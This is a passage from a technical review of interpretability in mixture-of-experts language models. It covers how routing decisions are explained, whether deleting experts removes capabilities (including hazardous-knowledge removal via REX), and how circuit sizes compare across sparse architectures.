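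RouterInterp does clearly better than the alternatives, but its score of 0.49 still leaves much of the routing unexplained. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions found 64% of the active passages, and only 47% of the passages they picked out were correct. Adding latents improves the score but lengthens the description. Going from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens and raised the score by only about 0.03.

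### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why routing is hard to read even though the router is simple. A linear router gives similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states. For two hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$, they prove that

$$\lVert Rh_1-Rh_2\rVert\le\lVert R\Pi\rVert\,\lVert\Pi(h_1-h_2)\rVert+\lVert R(I-\Pi)(h_1-h_2)\rVert ,$$

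where $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions in which hidden states vary. The difference between the two sets of scores can't exceed the distance between the hidden states in those directions, times the most the router can stretch such a distance, plus a remainder for all other directions. The remainder is small if most of the variation lies in the main directions.

In the example with four experts, the router multiplies every distance by √3, or about 1.73. Moving the hidden state from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) therefore moves the scores by a distance of 0.17, and A and D remain the top two. The bound limits how far the scores move, but even a small move can change which experts are chosen. The hidden states (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) are close together, but the first goes to A and D and the second to B and D, because A and B have nearly equal scores.

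The bound holds in only one direction, since very different hidden states can have similar scores. In tests on five models, Wang and colleagues found that nearby hidden states always had similar scores, but distant ones sometimes did too. So knowing which experts a token used doesn't reveal what its hidden state contains.

They also looked at solutions that 60 language models wrote to 30 competition problems in mathematics. For each solution, they listed the experts that did 80% of the work and compared the lists. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their experts. Solutions to different problems by the same model overlapped about as much. (An overlap of 60% means, for example, that two lists of 20 experts have 15 in common, out of 25 different experts in all.)

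Routing therefore depends on more than the mathematical problem. It can still be meaningful, because an expert that closes LaTeX brackets would respond more to how a solution is written than to the problem it solves. But some cases are harder to explain. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts it used for the two diverged only once it began to answer.

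### Can all three claims be true?

The neurons in an expert can each have a single meaning even when the router sends that expert unrelated subjects. For example, one neuron can respond to bruises and another to diodes. Lasy and colleagues suggest that single-meaning neurons and mixed routing go together, since subjects that rarely co-occur can share an expert without interfering with each other.

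A weaker form of the claim about whole experts holds. Some experts mainly write features from one subject, as the Java expert does, while others can only be described by listing several jobs. The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of model. An average expert in gpt-oss-20b receives 12.5% of all tokens, because the model uses 4 of its 32 experts for each token. No narrow subject makes up that much of ordinary text. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more and smaller experts, but each still receives 6.25% of tokens on average. Even its Java expert must therefore process many tokens unrelated to Java, unless it receives far fewer tokens than average or the text is mostly code.

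The claim that people can understand routing decisions has the weakest support. Lasy and colleagues can predict routing fairly well from all the active latents on a token, with a classifier F1 score of 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. The score drops to 0.19 when the classifier uses only one latent per token, so routing usually depends on many features at once.

### What the router reads

The router's rule is simple, but its input is hard to interpret. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router has one row of 2,048 numbers for each of the 128 experts. It computes the dot product of each row with the token's hidden state and sends the token to the eight experts with the highest results. The hidden state is dense, and earlier layers have combined information in it about the word, its context and its likely continuation. Explaining why a token went to the Java expert therefore requires explaining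 how those layers produced a vector whose dot product with that expert's row was among the eight highest.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) separates the part of the hidden state that affects routing from the part that can't. With 128 experts, at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions can affect the router's scores, which leaves at least 1,920 that can't. Across six MoE models, information about language, token identity and position was mostly in the part that can't affect routing, especially in the middle layers.

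The part of the residual stream that a router reads predicts the top expert in its own layer about 99% of the time, but the top expert in the next layer only about 35% of the time. The part it can't read predicts the next layer's top expert about 65% to 75% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts turn this unread part into the signal for the next router, although the next layer's attention also changes the stream before that router reads it.

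This fits the idea that routing shifts some complexity into the router's input, since earlier layers have to prepare the information for each routing choice. It isn't proof, because Ye and colleagues didn't compare their models with matching dense ones. A dense model's residual stream is also full of overlapping features, so much of the complexity might be there without any routing.

One proposal is to interpret a token's path through several layers instead of single experts. In layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same sequence of top experts often had related meanings, even in different languages. One path grouped "overseas" with two Chinese words for the same idea. But coherent groups are easy to get when the groups are small enough. Clusters based on the part of the hidden state that doesn't affect routing were just as interpretable, though they mostly collected repetitions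 of one token. Nine layers of 32 experts also allow about 35 trillion possible paths. Identifying a path therefore takes 45 bits per token, even though the path records only the top expert in each layer.

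## Can a capability be removed by removing experts?

Removing experts from an ordinary MoE model seldom removes one capability cleanly. Other experts can often compensate, so the capability may barely weaken, and when it does weaken, other capabilities tend to suffer too. Removal works better in models trained to keep different material in different experts.

Removing experts is an attractive way to remove a capability because experts are separate blocks of weights. If everything a model knew about viruses were in 20 experts, a developer could delete those 20 and release the rest.

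### Frequent use is not dependence

The router's choices show which experts ran, but not whether the prediction depended on them. An expert might run on every comma yet produce output that later layers don't use or that duplicates another active expert's. Even so, methods for shrinking MoE models often rank experts by how much the router uses them and delete the lowest-ranked.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such rankings predict the effect of removing an expert. They used three models and four statistics: how often the router picks an expert, its average weight when picked, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. At each of 200 tokens, they removed the highest-ranked active expert and measured the rise in loss, then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If a statistic predicts the effect well,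 removing the highest-ranked expert should raise the loss more.

None of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic reliably predicted which expert mattered more. The effect size (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) stayed below 0.23. Engmann and colleagues also ranked experts by their router weight on each token, which gave a clear result only in the last layer of OLMoE, with an effect size of 0.231. If the differences follow a bell curve, the expert with the larger weight mattered more on only about 59% of tokens. The margin of error on the effect sizes was about 0.14, so the other statistics could still be weakly related to an expert's importance.

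Redundancy is a likely reason. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE, removing seven of a token's eight active experts from one layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, which lowered the typical probability of the right token by at most 8%. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431 and lowered the probability by 35%. Permanently deleting experts from every layer could do far more damage than these tests suggest, since each test affected only one layer.

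### Six families of experts in Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whole groups of experts in Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model. Each layer has 128 experts, of which eight run on each token, plus a shared expert that always runs. For each of Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning, the researchers picked the 16 experts that the router favoured most compared with other text. They preregistered these six families before removing any experts.

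To remove a family, they blocked its 16 experts in every layer, so the router had to choose among the other 112. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

- The loss on its own material had to rise by more than it did after removing 16 random experts. The limit was the average of about ten random removals plus two standard deviations.
- The largest rise on other material had to be at most a third of the rise on its own. Languages were compared only with languages, and capabilities only with capabilities.

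| Family removed | Rise on own material | Limit from random removals | Largest rise elsewhere | Second rise divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |
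| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

Removing the Arabic family cut the typical probability of the right token in Arabic text from about 12% to 2%. Arabic, Spanish and mathematics all pass the preregistered rule, though Spanish passes by only 0.002. Salomone and colleagues base their conclusion on a stricter rule that allows for sampling error. It requires the highest plausible damage elsewhere to be less than a third of the lowest plausible damage to the family's own material, and only Arabic passes.

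### How the verdicts change

The result for Spanish depends on the text. Removing the Spanish family was selective on one collection of translated passages, but on Wikipedia articles it also raised the loss on Arabic, almost exactly to the limit. The two families share two of their 16 experts, but the researchers didn't test whether those two cause the effect on Arabic.

Whether removing the mathematics family affects only mathematics depends on the measure. The table's figures use the probability the model gives to a reference solution, and by that measure the damage to general reasoning is small. When the model had to solve problems itself, removing the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general questions, so the family was not selective. Salomone and colleagues suggest that both tasks use the same reasoning, which matters less when the model only scores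 a short answer.

Code shows the opposite pattern. Removing the family of code experts did not measurably change how well the model solved programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of those problems by 1.29 and on mathematics problems by 0.62. These experts help the model process code, but it may not need them to write code.

The accuracy tests are too small to settle either case. They used 25 mathematics problems, 60 programming problems and 80 general questions, each in a single run, so the 16-point drop in mathematics is a difference of four problems.

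Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic is easy to separate because it has its own script and vocabulary, but Chinese does too and it clearly failed. They acknowledge that they can't say why Arabic is special. The Arabic result seems solid, because it held up when they repeated the test with full-precision weights instead of compressed ones, with a rise of 1.81. Spanish then narrowly failed even the preregistered rule.

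The positive control was a search for known groups of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The top experts for different languages overlapped by 0.60, while those for languages and tasks overlapped by only 0.19, as earlier work had found. In Command A+, the overlap was 0.49 between languages and 0.40 between languages and capabilities. The control shows that the method can detect separate groups in the routing. The overlaps don't show whether removing such a group would be selective, and there was no negative control.

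The test may also underestimate how modular the model is. Each family seems to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer and expert 30 in the next are different networks, and training does not push them toward related functions. Families chosen separately for each layer might be more selective.

### Removing single facts

A narrow fact may be easier to locate than a whole subject. A model often answers a question correctly in some languages but not in others. For each question, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for experts that the router used more in the languages in which the model answered correctly.

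To avoid experts with more general functions, they subtracted each expert's average use in each language, ignored the first and last layers, and excluded experts that ranked near the top on many questions. From the rest, they selected at most 25 experts per question that passed a statistical test and had a large enough difference in router weight. They then blocked all the selected experts and asked the question again in every language.

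| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the model | 5,760 | 6,144 |
| Average number blocked per question | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Right answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost after blocking another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost after blocking random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Blocking about 0.3% of the experts therefore removed a large share of the right answers, and blocking the experts for one question had little effect on others. This is good evidence that the effect is selective, although neither control was matched for how heavily the question uses the blocked experts. A stricter control would block experts that are just as active on the question but unrelated to whether the answer is right.

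Blocking experts made GLM-4.5-Air lose the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions, so most facts survived in some form. The method also worked much less well when the model was right in more than 80% of languages, so it needs facts that the model knows unreliably. Blocking experts turned 3% to 4% of wrong answers into right ones. Bandarkar and colleagues think this suggests that the model can reach an answer by other routes, which would also explain why many right answers survived.

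Increasing the router scores of the chosen experts didn't help the model answer in the other languages. The experts may support one step in retrieving a fact without storing the fact itself.

For broader subjects, the expert may be the wrong unit to remove. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside experts by how much they write to the residual stream on each kind of text, such as medicine or code. In six models, the top 6.25% of neurons for two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58% to 74%, compared with 15% to 24% for different kinds. These neurons were concentrated in some experts, but the same experts also held neurons for other subjects, so deleting a whole expert would remove both.

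### A quarter of a million experts

One response is to make experts so narrow that each has only one job. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, trained models with 262,144 experts in every layer. To save memory, they built these from 512 first halves and 512 second halves. In one version, expert $(i,j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i x+b_i)+c_j ,$$

where $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the first half, and $V_j$ and $c_j$ to the second. Each half belongs to 512 experts, so deleting one expert blocks a combination but leaves its weights in the model. Training also penalises the router for spreading a token over several experts, so any gain in modularity may not come from the number of experts alone.

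Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. They then deleted the experts for each of 14 subjects in turn and tested the model on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy on the targeted subject fell by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points, averaging 2.7. This drop is larger than it sounds because models of this size score only about 35% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

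The side effects were often large relative to the intended effects. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5 points and the biology score by 2.4. Deleting the physics experts lowered the physics score by 1.2 points but the chemistry score by 1.7. Under the selectivity limit from the Command A+ test, only engineering and health pass. Some of this is noise, since a single answer on the 145-question engineering test changes the score by 0.7 points.

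Programming languages were much easier to separate. Park and colleagues trained another model on code and measured how many problems it could solve in at least one of 100 attempts:

| Experts deleted for | Fall in that language (points) | Largest fall in another |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.6 | 2.9 (Lua) |
| PHP | 26.6 | 3.0 (Python) |
| Java | 20.4 | 5.3 (Python) |
| Lua | 15.7 | 2.5 (PHP) |
| C++ | 15.2 | 3.5 (Python) |
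| JavaScript | 9.1 | 3.1 (PHP) |

Here, every language except JavaScript meets the one-third limit. The difference from school subjects fits Salomone and colleagues' suggestion that routing separates visible properties of text more easily than shared reasoning. Python and PHP look different, while physics and chemistry questions can need the same algebra.

Deleting experts linked to toxic language had a more gradual effect. Deleting 4.1% of experts reduced the probability of toxic output on provocative prompts from 93% to 77%, and average performance on eight benchmarks didn't change. Deleting 14.4% reduced the probability to 56% but also lowered average performance by about one point.

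No expert in OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model, was specialised enough to meet the criterion used to select Monet's experts for deletion, so the researchers deleted the most active expert for each subject. Performance also fell on unrelated subjects. The comparison favours Monet somewhat because the researchers used a different selection rule for each model.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) tried a smaller version of the same idea. Its models have about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert reads one direction and writes one direction, much like a single neuron. The router places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and picks the experts that point closest to the token's direction.

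Blocking one expert lowered the probability of words about time by 34%, and blocking another lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, mainly because the router rarely picked them on the test prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak limit each expert to one direction and call the experts monosemantic by construction, but their own inspection found that only about 15% were clearly monosemantic and about 65% were moderately polysemantic.

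### Training experts to work in groups

Ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping a subject within a small set of experts, because the router only has to pick a few experts that help predict the next token. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) encourages this grouping by making all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts.

For a document of $T$ tokens, the router first averages its probabilities $p_t$ over all tokens. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the pool:

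$$\mathcal D=\text{Top-}d\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right).$$

Each token then chooses its experts from this pool. Suppose a document has three tokens, and the router gives experts A, B, C and D these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

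With a pool of two, the document can use only experts A and C, so the third token goes to C when it would otherwise go to B. Over many documents, experts in the same pool learn to handle similar material together, without anyone labelling the subjects.

The load-balancing penalty could have undone this, because developers usually compute it over only a few documents, which spreads each document over many experts. EMO computed it over many documents at once, so that different documents could use different experts. EMO also varied the pool size at random, because a model trained with one size worked poorly at others.

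EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, and was trained on a trillion tokens. With all its experts, it scored 42.8% on MMLU, compared with 42.4% for an ordinary MoE model of the same design, though it was one or two points worse on several other tests. The researchers then kept only the experts that the router used most for each subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 point and the ordinary model about 10. With an eighth, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15, which left the ordinary model close to guessing on MMLU.

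Both models have the same number of experts and use the same number per token, so sparsity can't explain the difference. It comes from the shared pools. Adding the pools only in the last 50 billion tokens of training had a weaker effect:

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU, pools throughout | MMLU, pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
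| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

The routing also changed. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts they used, the ordinary model's groups included prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's included health and US politics.

But these tests show only that a group of experts is enough to handle a subject. If the 32 best experts for biology were deleted, the other 96 might still answer many of the same questions. Wang and colleagues suggest disabling groups of experts to block unwanted material, such as gambling in an app for children, but whether this works would need a separate test.

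### Experts made to be removed

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, trained models so that removing certain experts would remove hazardous knowledge. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer of a finished MoE model, copied from the experts activated more by hazardous text than by ordinary text. Hazardous text then updates only the new experts, and ordinary text updates only the original ones. Additional penalties train the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Developers then remove the new experts and use a standard unlearning method to weaken any hazardous knowledge that remains.

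In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health. Putting the experts back restored the hazardous knowledge, which shows that much of it was stored in them.

The separation was less complete in another model, Intern-S2. Before the extra unlearning step, removing the new experts lowered the hazardous score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, so most of the knowledge was still outside them. The effect was specific to the new experts, since removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%. After unlearning, the score without the new experts fell to 29.6%.

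The removal also lasted better than unlearning alone. After further training of Qwen3.5 on general instructions, the hazardous score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with the same unlearning method on its own. However, the new experts were put back for this training and removed again afterwards, so they could absorb what the model relearned. Someone who downloads the public version would train it without them, which is a harder test of whether the knowledge is gone.

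## What happens when two kinds of sparsity are compared or combined?

In direct comparisons, an ordinary network's neurons give circuits about as small as those made of dictionary latents. Combining some kinds of sparsity also makes a network's parts easier to label. But no published study seems to have compared circuit sizes across all five locations at equal loss or compute, so nobody knows which location gives the smallest circuits.

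### Neurons against latents

Marks and colleagues needed far fewer latents than neurons to account for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m. When Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, this advantage largely disappeared.

They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They then kept the top-ranked units, replaced the others with their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. If $m$ is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, a circuit's faithfulness is

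$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{no units})}{m(\text{all units})-m(\text{no units})}.$$

For example, if the gap is 4 with all units, 0 with none and 3.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 95%. They also removed only the circuit, which should bring the gap close to its value with no units.

The ranking method, RelP, uses slopes as Marks and colleagues did, but first treats attention patterns, the numbers that normalisation divides by, and part of the activation function as constants. In Llama, a neuron's activation is $g\,\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are its two inputs. If $g=2$ and $u=3$, the activation is about 5.3. With $\sigma(g)$ held constant, multiplying each input by its slope gives 5.3 for each, for a total of 10.6, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the slopes so that the contributions add up to the activation.

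With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits of latents from feed-forward outputs were about the same size. Latents had still shown an advantage under an older method that averages slopes at ten points. The count also favored the dictionaries, since their circuits could again include error nodes, which neurons don't need.

Li and Subramani's latent circuits were a tenth the size of their neuron circuits, but the study didn't test whether the circuits were sufficient, so this is not a comparison at equal faithfulness.

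### Activations and outputs

Much of the difference from earlier work comes from what counts as a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, each feed-forward block turns the activations of 14,336 neurons into 4,096 output channels, and earlier comparisons treated those channels as the neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output channels.

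Suppose a neuron for plural nouns writes in the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Keeping this neuron takes only one node, but keeping its output takes all four channels, which also carry every other neuron's output.

Arora and colleagues suggest a more general reason. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons. Nothing similar favours individual output channels in a dense network. Apart from some rescaling, one could rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the network would make the same predictions using completely different channels.

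### Still too many neurons to read

A circuit of 200 neurons is small for a model with 458,752 of them, but it is hard to read. Some of the neurons also need more than one label. One is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

In another test, Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. However, the researchers chose the scaling factor separately for each group, from a range of −4 to 4, and the explanation leaves out the other 234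 neurons.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically. RelP also treats attention patterns as fixed, so these circuits don't explain why a head attends to a particular token.

### Sparse weights and sparse activations

Sparse weights seem to make activations sparser too. The residual stream is rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is high when most values are close to the mean and a few are far away. It is 1 for a list of fifty 5s and fifty −5s, 3 for a bell curve, and 50 for a list of 98 zeros, one 5 and one −5.

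Kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser. One likely reason is that sparse weights give individual channels a special role, since rotating the residual stream would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones.

Adding a mild limit on activations improved the trade-off between pretraining loss and circuit size, but a stricter limit made it worse again.

They also conclude that sparse weights let more activations be nonzero before features become polysemantic. The evidence is the same trade-off between loss and circuit size, so it gives little direct information about how many meanings each feature has.

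Gao and colleagues conjecture that a network could have more nonzero weights without computing in superposition if each token used only some of its experts, an effect they compare to that of sparse weights on activations. With 8 of 128 experts active, for example, the network could store 16 times as many nonzero expert weights as each token uses. They have not tested this, and the router's choices would also need explaining.

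### Sparse neurons inside experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, combined sparse activations with experts. Their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU in each expert and sends tokens to the experts in which the fewest neurons are likely to fire. To avoid running every expert, the router treats the inputs to expert $j$'s neurons as a bell curve and estimates the share that are positive as

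$$\Phi(\mu_j/\sigma_j),$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the curve's mean and standard deviation, estimated from the token and the expert's weights, and $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a point. If the mean is one standard deviation below zero, about 16% of the neurons should fire, or 325 out of 2,048. At 1.5 standard deviations below zero, only about 137 should fire, so the router prefers that expert.

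They first tested the design on chess, where the board position provides known features. Eight-layer models learned to predict the next character in game records. For each token, the MoE models used two of eight experts, each with 2,048 neurons. The dense models had 4,096 neurons per layer.

There are 768 possible facts of the form "a white knight is on f3". Coverage is the F1 score of the best single neuron for each fact, averaged over all the facts. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons that are at least 95% precise for some fact can together recover the whole board.

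| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, GELU, trained longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE with the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| MoE with ReLU experts only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X, with both | 0.428 | 0.840 |
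| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |

ReLU slightly lowered both scores in the dense model, but inside experts it raised the reconstruction score by about 0.1. This suggests that the two kinds of sparsity work better together than ReLU does alone. The new router added little to the scores, although it cut the number of active neurons from 313 to 166.

Much of the gain depends on the starting point. The main MoE-X model began with the weights of a trained dense model. A version trained from scratch had a slightly lower reconstruction score than a dense model with extra training. Yang and colleagues point out that each expert sees only some of the tokens and so gets less training. The MoE models also had 16,384 neurons per layer, four times as many as the dense models, which favours them on coverage because there are more neurons to search for the best match.

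On ordinary text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, against 22.8 for GPT-2 Small and 18.4 for an ordinary MoE model. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised its perplexity to 31.6. MoE-X needs no reconstruction because its neurons are part of the model.

A language model then wrote descriptions of 1,000 neurons or latents and used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate each one. The active passages covered the whole range of activation strengths. The small MoE-X did about as well as the SAE for GPT-2 Small, and a medium-sized MoE-X did better. But the small MoE-X uses 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 Small has 124 million, so the models weren't matched for size or compute.

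### One output channel per expert

In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) made the outputs of a feed-forward block sparse instead. Their MoWE model has 768 experts in each layer, and the router picks 38 of them per token. Each expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its 768 channels, and no two experts in a layer write to the same channel. Later layers can still mix the channels.

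They compared MoWE with a dense model and an ordinary MoE model on the same 10 billion tokens of science and code. To test a channel, a language model wrote a description from 20 passages that activated it strongly, then rated how well the description fitted 20 more. If $r$ is this rating and $q$ is the rating for another channel's description, both from 0 to 1, specificity is

$$\frac{r-q}{1-q}.$$

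A description that fits no better than another channel's scores 0.

| | Dense | Ordinary MoE | MoWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add operations per token (millions) | 133.2 | 137.8 | 133.4 |
| Total parameters (millions) | 103.5 | 363.7 | 274.2 |
| Loss | 2.452 | 2.22 | 2.417 |
| Specificity of output channels | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.523 |
| Specificity of SAE latents | 0.489 | – | 0.556 |

At nearly equal compute per token, MoWE's channels were about as easy to describe as the latents of a dictionary for the dense model. MoWE also had slightly lower loss than the dense model, though it has far more parameters. The ordinary MoE model predicted text best but had the least specific channels. In an ordinary MoE model, every active expert writes to every channel, so this result is compatible with that of Herbst and colleagues, who tested the neurons inside experts.

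The SAEs also used 38 latents per token, but chose them from 12,288. By the earlier formula, identifying the active latents takes about 368 bits per token, compared with 214 bits for MoWE's channels. However, the descriptions were tested only on strong activations, and looking only at those hid other meanings in SoLU models.

Mankash and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards refusing requests about explosives. They added seven stored channel values whenever a detector fired. MoWE then began a refusal on 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones, while the dense model did so on 2 hazardous requests and no harmless ones. The test measured only the next word, and it favours MoWE because seven values are a larger share of its 722 active channel values than of the dense model's 14,592.

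### Dictionaries for networks that are already sparse

Draye and colleagues combined sparse attention with transcoders, as described earlier, but no published study seems to have trained a dictionary on a network that was itself trained with sparse weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) comes closest, but it pruned 20% to 60% of the weights of three already trained models and did not retrain them.

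In Gemma 3 1B, the variance that SAEs failed to explain fell from 37% to 24% after the heaviest pruning with one method. But the model's perplexity rose from 64 to about 111,000, so the SAEs were reconstructing the activations of a model that hardly worked. In Llama 3.2 1B, where the same method removed half the weights and did much less damage, the unexplained variance rose slightly, from 36% to 38%.

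Borobia and colleagues also report that rare latents survived pruning better than common ones, but this may be an artefact of training. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds matched on less than 4% of their latents, while SAEs trained on the dense and pruned models, apparently with the same seed, often matched on more than half. A latent that rarely fires changes little during training, so it may match only because both SAEs started from the same random values.

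Dictionaries for MoE models are more common, and Lasy and colleagues used them to explain routing. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) instead uses routing to organise a dictionary. Each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B gets its own 512 dictionary latents. When the router picks eight experts, only their latents are available, and at most four per expert can be active.

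This dictionary explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. A dictionary of the same total size, organised by the experts' ranks in the router's scores, explained 48.1%. When Bistras and Johnson shuffled which expert used which set of latents for each text, the figure fell to 38.7%. The router's choice is therefore useful for a dictionary, but some of the benefit is automatic, because each expert can write in at most 704 of the layer's 2,816 dimensions and knowing the expert already narrows down its output. They did not test whether the latents were easier to interpret or corresponded to what the model uses.

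### Why circuit sizes cannot be ranked

The chess experiments of Yang and colleagues and the MoWE comparison come closest to holding capability or compute equal. Neither includes sparse weights or sparse attention, and both measure how well single units match concepts, not how many units a behaviour needs. Circuit sizes from separate papers can't fill this gap, because researchers count different things and stop at different points:

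| Circuit | Size | What counts as one unit | When the circuit is good enough | What replaces the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string (Gao and colleagues) | 12 | A neuron or channel, at all token positions | Task loss of 0.15, followed by some trimming by hand | Average over the training text |
| Next word in a story (Korznikov and colleagues) | 12 (median) | A neuron; attention is not counted | 95% of the original probability, on one prompt | Zero |
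| Subject-verb agreement (Arora and colleagues) | About 200 | A neuron at one token position | Nearly all of the preference for the right verb | Average over a set of sentences |
| "The princess lost" (Bushnaq and colleagues) | 150 | A weight component at one token position | Withstands an adversary reasonably well, on one prompt | Whatever strengths the adversary chooses |

Counting a neuron once per position instead of once overall can make a circuit several times larger. If the same 40 neurons matter at five positions, Gao and colleagues would count 40 nodes and Arora and colleagues would count 200. The stopping points also differ. If a network gives the right verb a probability of 70%, a perfectly faithful circuit would have a task loss of 0.36, above the limit of 0.15.

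Circuit size also depends on the search method. At every task loss they tried, Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits by learning which nodes to keep than by taking the nodes with the highest gradient scores. The search method could therefore explain part of any gap between their circuits and those of Arora and colleagues. Gao and colleagues warn that numbers are hard to compare even between plots in their own paper, because they changed the settings between experiments.
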